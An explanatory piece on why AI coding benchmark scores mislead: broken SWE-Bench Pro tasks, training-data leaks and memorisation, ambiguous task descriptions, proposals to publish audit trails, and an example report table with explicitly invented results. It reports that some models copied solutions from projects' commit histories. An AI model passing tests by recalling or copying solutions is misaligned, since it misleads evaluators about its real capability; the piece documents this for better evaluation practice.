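OpenAI gives the reasons in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the broken share as about 30%.

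The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that let incomplete work pass. The estimate may be low because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had let through.

These figures are also a reason to doubt the 80.3%. By the agents' count, about 23% of the tasks had faults other than lenient tests. A model that failed all of these tasks and passed every other one would have scored about 77%. The best model must therefore have passed some tasks that the agents considered unfair, whether by luck, good judgement or memory.

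According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions directly from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Most of the 57-point rise may still reflect better models, but nobody has published a breakdown of its causes.

Repairing the benchmark is slow. A corrected version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revised 102 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty, 75 of them because their tests were too strict. Aggarwal and Hu's judges still flagged 31% of the tasks outside those 75.

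### What the safeguards fail to prevent

Benchmark makers have four common ways to keep tasks out of training data, and each leaves a gap:

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A rolling set, which adds new tasks regularly | Models can't have trained on tasks newer than their data | New tasks that reuse old code, and changes in difficulty over time |
| Private tasks | The public web has no copies | Leaks through the owner's own data or through prompts that a model provider stores |
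| A canary string, a unique marker in the benchmark's files | Developers can find the files and remove them | Copies without the marker, reworded tasks, and developers who don't filter |
| Newly written tasks | No public solution exists at first | Leaks after publication, and unclear descriptions |

Choosing projects created after a model's stated training cutoff does not guarantee that the model hasn't memorised their code. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 code projects created in the last three months of 2023, roughly after the stated cutoffs of three older models. It found strong signs of memorisation in 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model, compared with about 29 expected by chance at the threshold it used. The projects may have contained older code, or the stated cutoffs may have been inexact.

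Private code can still end up in training data. In July 2026, the code-editor company Cursor released Grok 4.5, a model it had trained with SpaceXAI. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to the announcement that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data and given the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark of tasks from real sessions in its editor. Cursor said the exact effect was unclear, left the CursorBench score out of its results and removed the data for future models.

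The footnote doesn't say that the tasks or their solutions leaked, so the advantage may have come from knowing the surrounding code. But no outsider could have discovered the leak, and a less candid company could have published the score. Cursor has since moved to CursorBench 4.1, where Grok 4.7 scored 48.6%, which can't be compared with scores on the older version.

Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 original tasks based on 91 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI. The solutions have never been submitted to those projects, and the hand-written tests check behaviour instead of a particular implementation. This is a strong defence against recall for models trained before DeepSWE's release. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page lists the benchmark under a permissive open licence, so anyone may republish the tasks and later models may train on them.

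New tasks can also be unclear. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 descriptions left out at least one requirement that most of the models that passed the official tests then skipped. One description called for a recovery signal after "consecutive successful checks" but didn't specify when the count should restart. Because those models passed anyway, such gaps are more likely to let incomplete programs pass than to make good ones fail.

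The auditors could find these gaps only because DeepSWE is open. Keeping tasks secret protects them from leaking but also hides their faults. A reasonable compromise for the suite of games is to publish the familiar half, show the private half to one independent reviewer, and publish each private game when a new one replaces it. The tester should also send the private prompts only through a service that promises not to train on them.

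### Publishing the evidence with the score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score should come with the results of any manual review, the unstated details that the tests require, the steps taken against leakage, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should report a separate score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

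The second score can differ a lot from the first. The top 30 submissions averaged about 75% on the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark and 88% on the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu did not flag. The flagged tasks were harder on average, so the higher figure can't simply be taken as the true score, but reporting both scores shows readers how much the result depends on the disputed tasks.

Companies already disclose some of this. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement mentions evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 announcement mentions problems flagged in memorisation checks. These footnotes don't give the size of the effect. Similarly, OpenAI published totals from its audit of SWE-Bench Pro but not which tasks it judged broken, so nobody else can recalculate a score without those tasks.

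Evaluators should report signs of recall for each task, because an average can hide where they occurred. *ReproBAIT* (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild three biological AI tools from research papers, and a judge model found clear or possible signs of recall in 24 of 72 attempts. Seventeen of those 24 attempts were at the same tool, so results from the other two are much better evidence that the agents could do the work themselves.

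### A report for the snake game

A report on one game can fit in a table. The example below uses invented results, apart from the GitHub count, and borrows the lighthouse game as the unfamiliar task:

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact model name, date, temperature 1, no tools or internet access |
| Prompt and pass rule | Full text of both, with the date the tester fixed them |
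| Attempts | 20 per prompt, all counted. No refusals or substitute games |
| Snake | 19 of 20 passed (95%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 99%) |
| Familiarity | Very high. GitHub listed 850 projects tagged as snake games by about 2019 |
| Nearest public match | Highest 12-token containment 58%, longest shared run 34 tokens. Of 200 human-written games from before 2021, 70 had a match at least as close |
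| Shrinking snake | 15 of 20 passed (53% to 89%). In four of the five failures, the snake still grew |
| Lighthouse game | 17 of 20 passed (64% to 95%) |
| Lighthouse game, beam gets shorter | 16 of 20 passed (58% to 92%) |
| Estimated score inflation | 15 points, with an interval from −17 to +47 |
| Known faults | The tests don't check touch controls or appearance |
| Claim supported | The model usually writes a working Snake game from this prompt, and it built one unpublished game in most attempts |

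The evidence supports only a modest claim. The nearest match gives no sign of unusual copying, but the model could still have used a memorised template, and the four snakes that grew when they should have shrunk suggest that it sometimes did. The inflation estimate is too imprecise to show whether familiarity raised the score, and one invented game can't represent all unpublished games. To claim that the model can write small browser games in general, the tester would need results from the whole suite, listed separately for each kind of game.

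The tester should publish the snake programs and their tests with the table, including the failures. Anyone who disagrees with the pass rule can then apply another one and recalculate the score.
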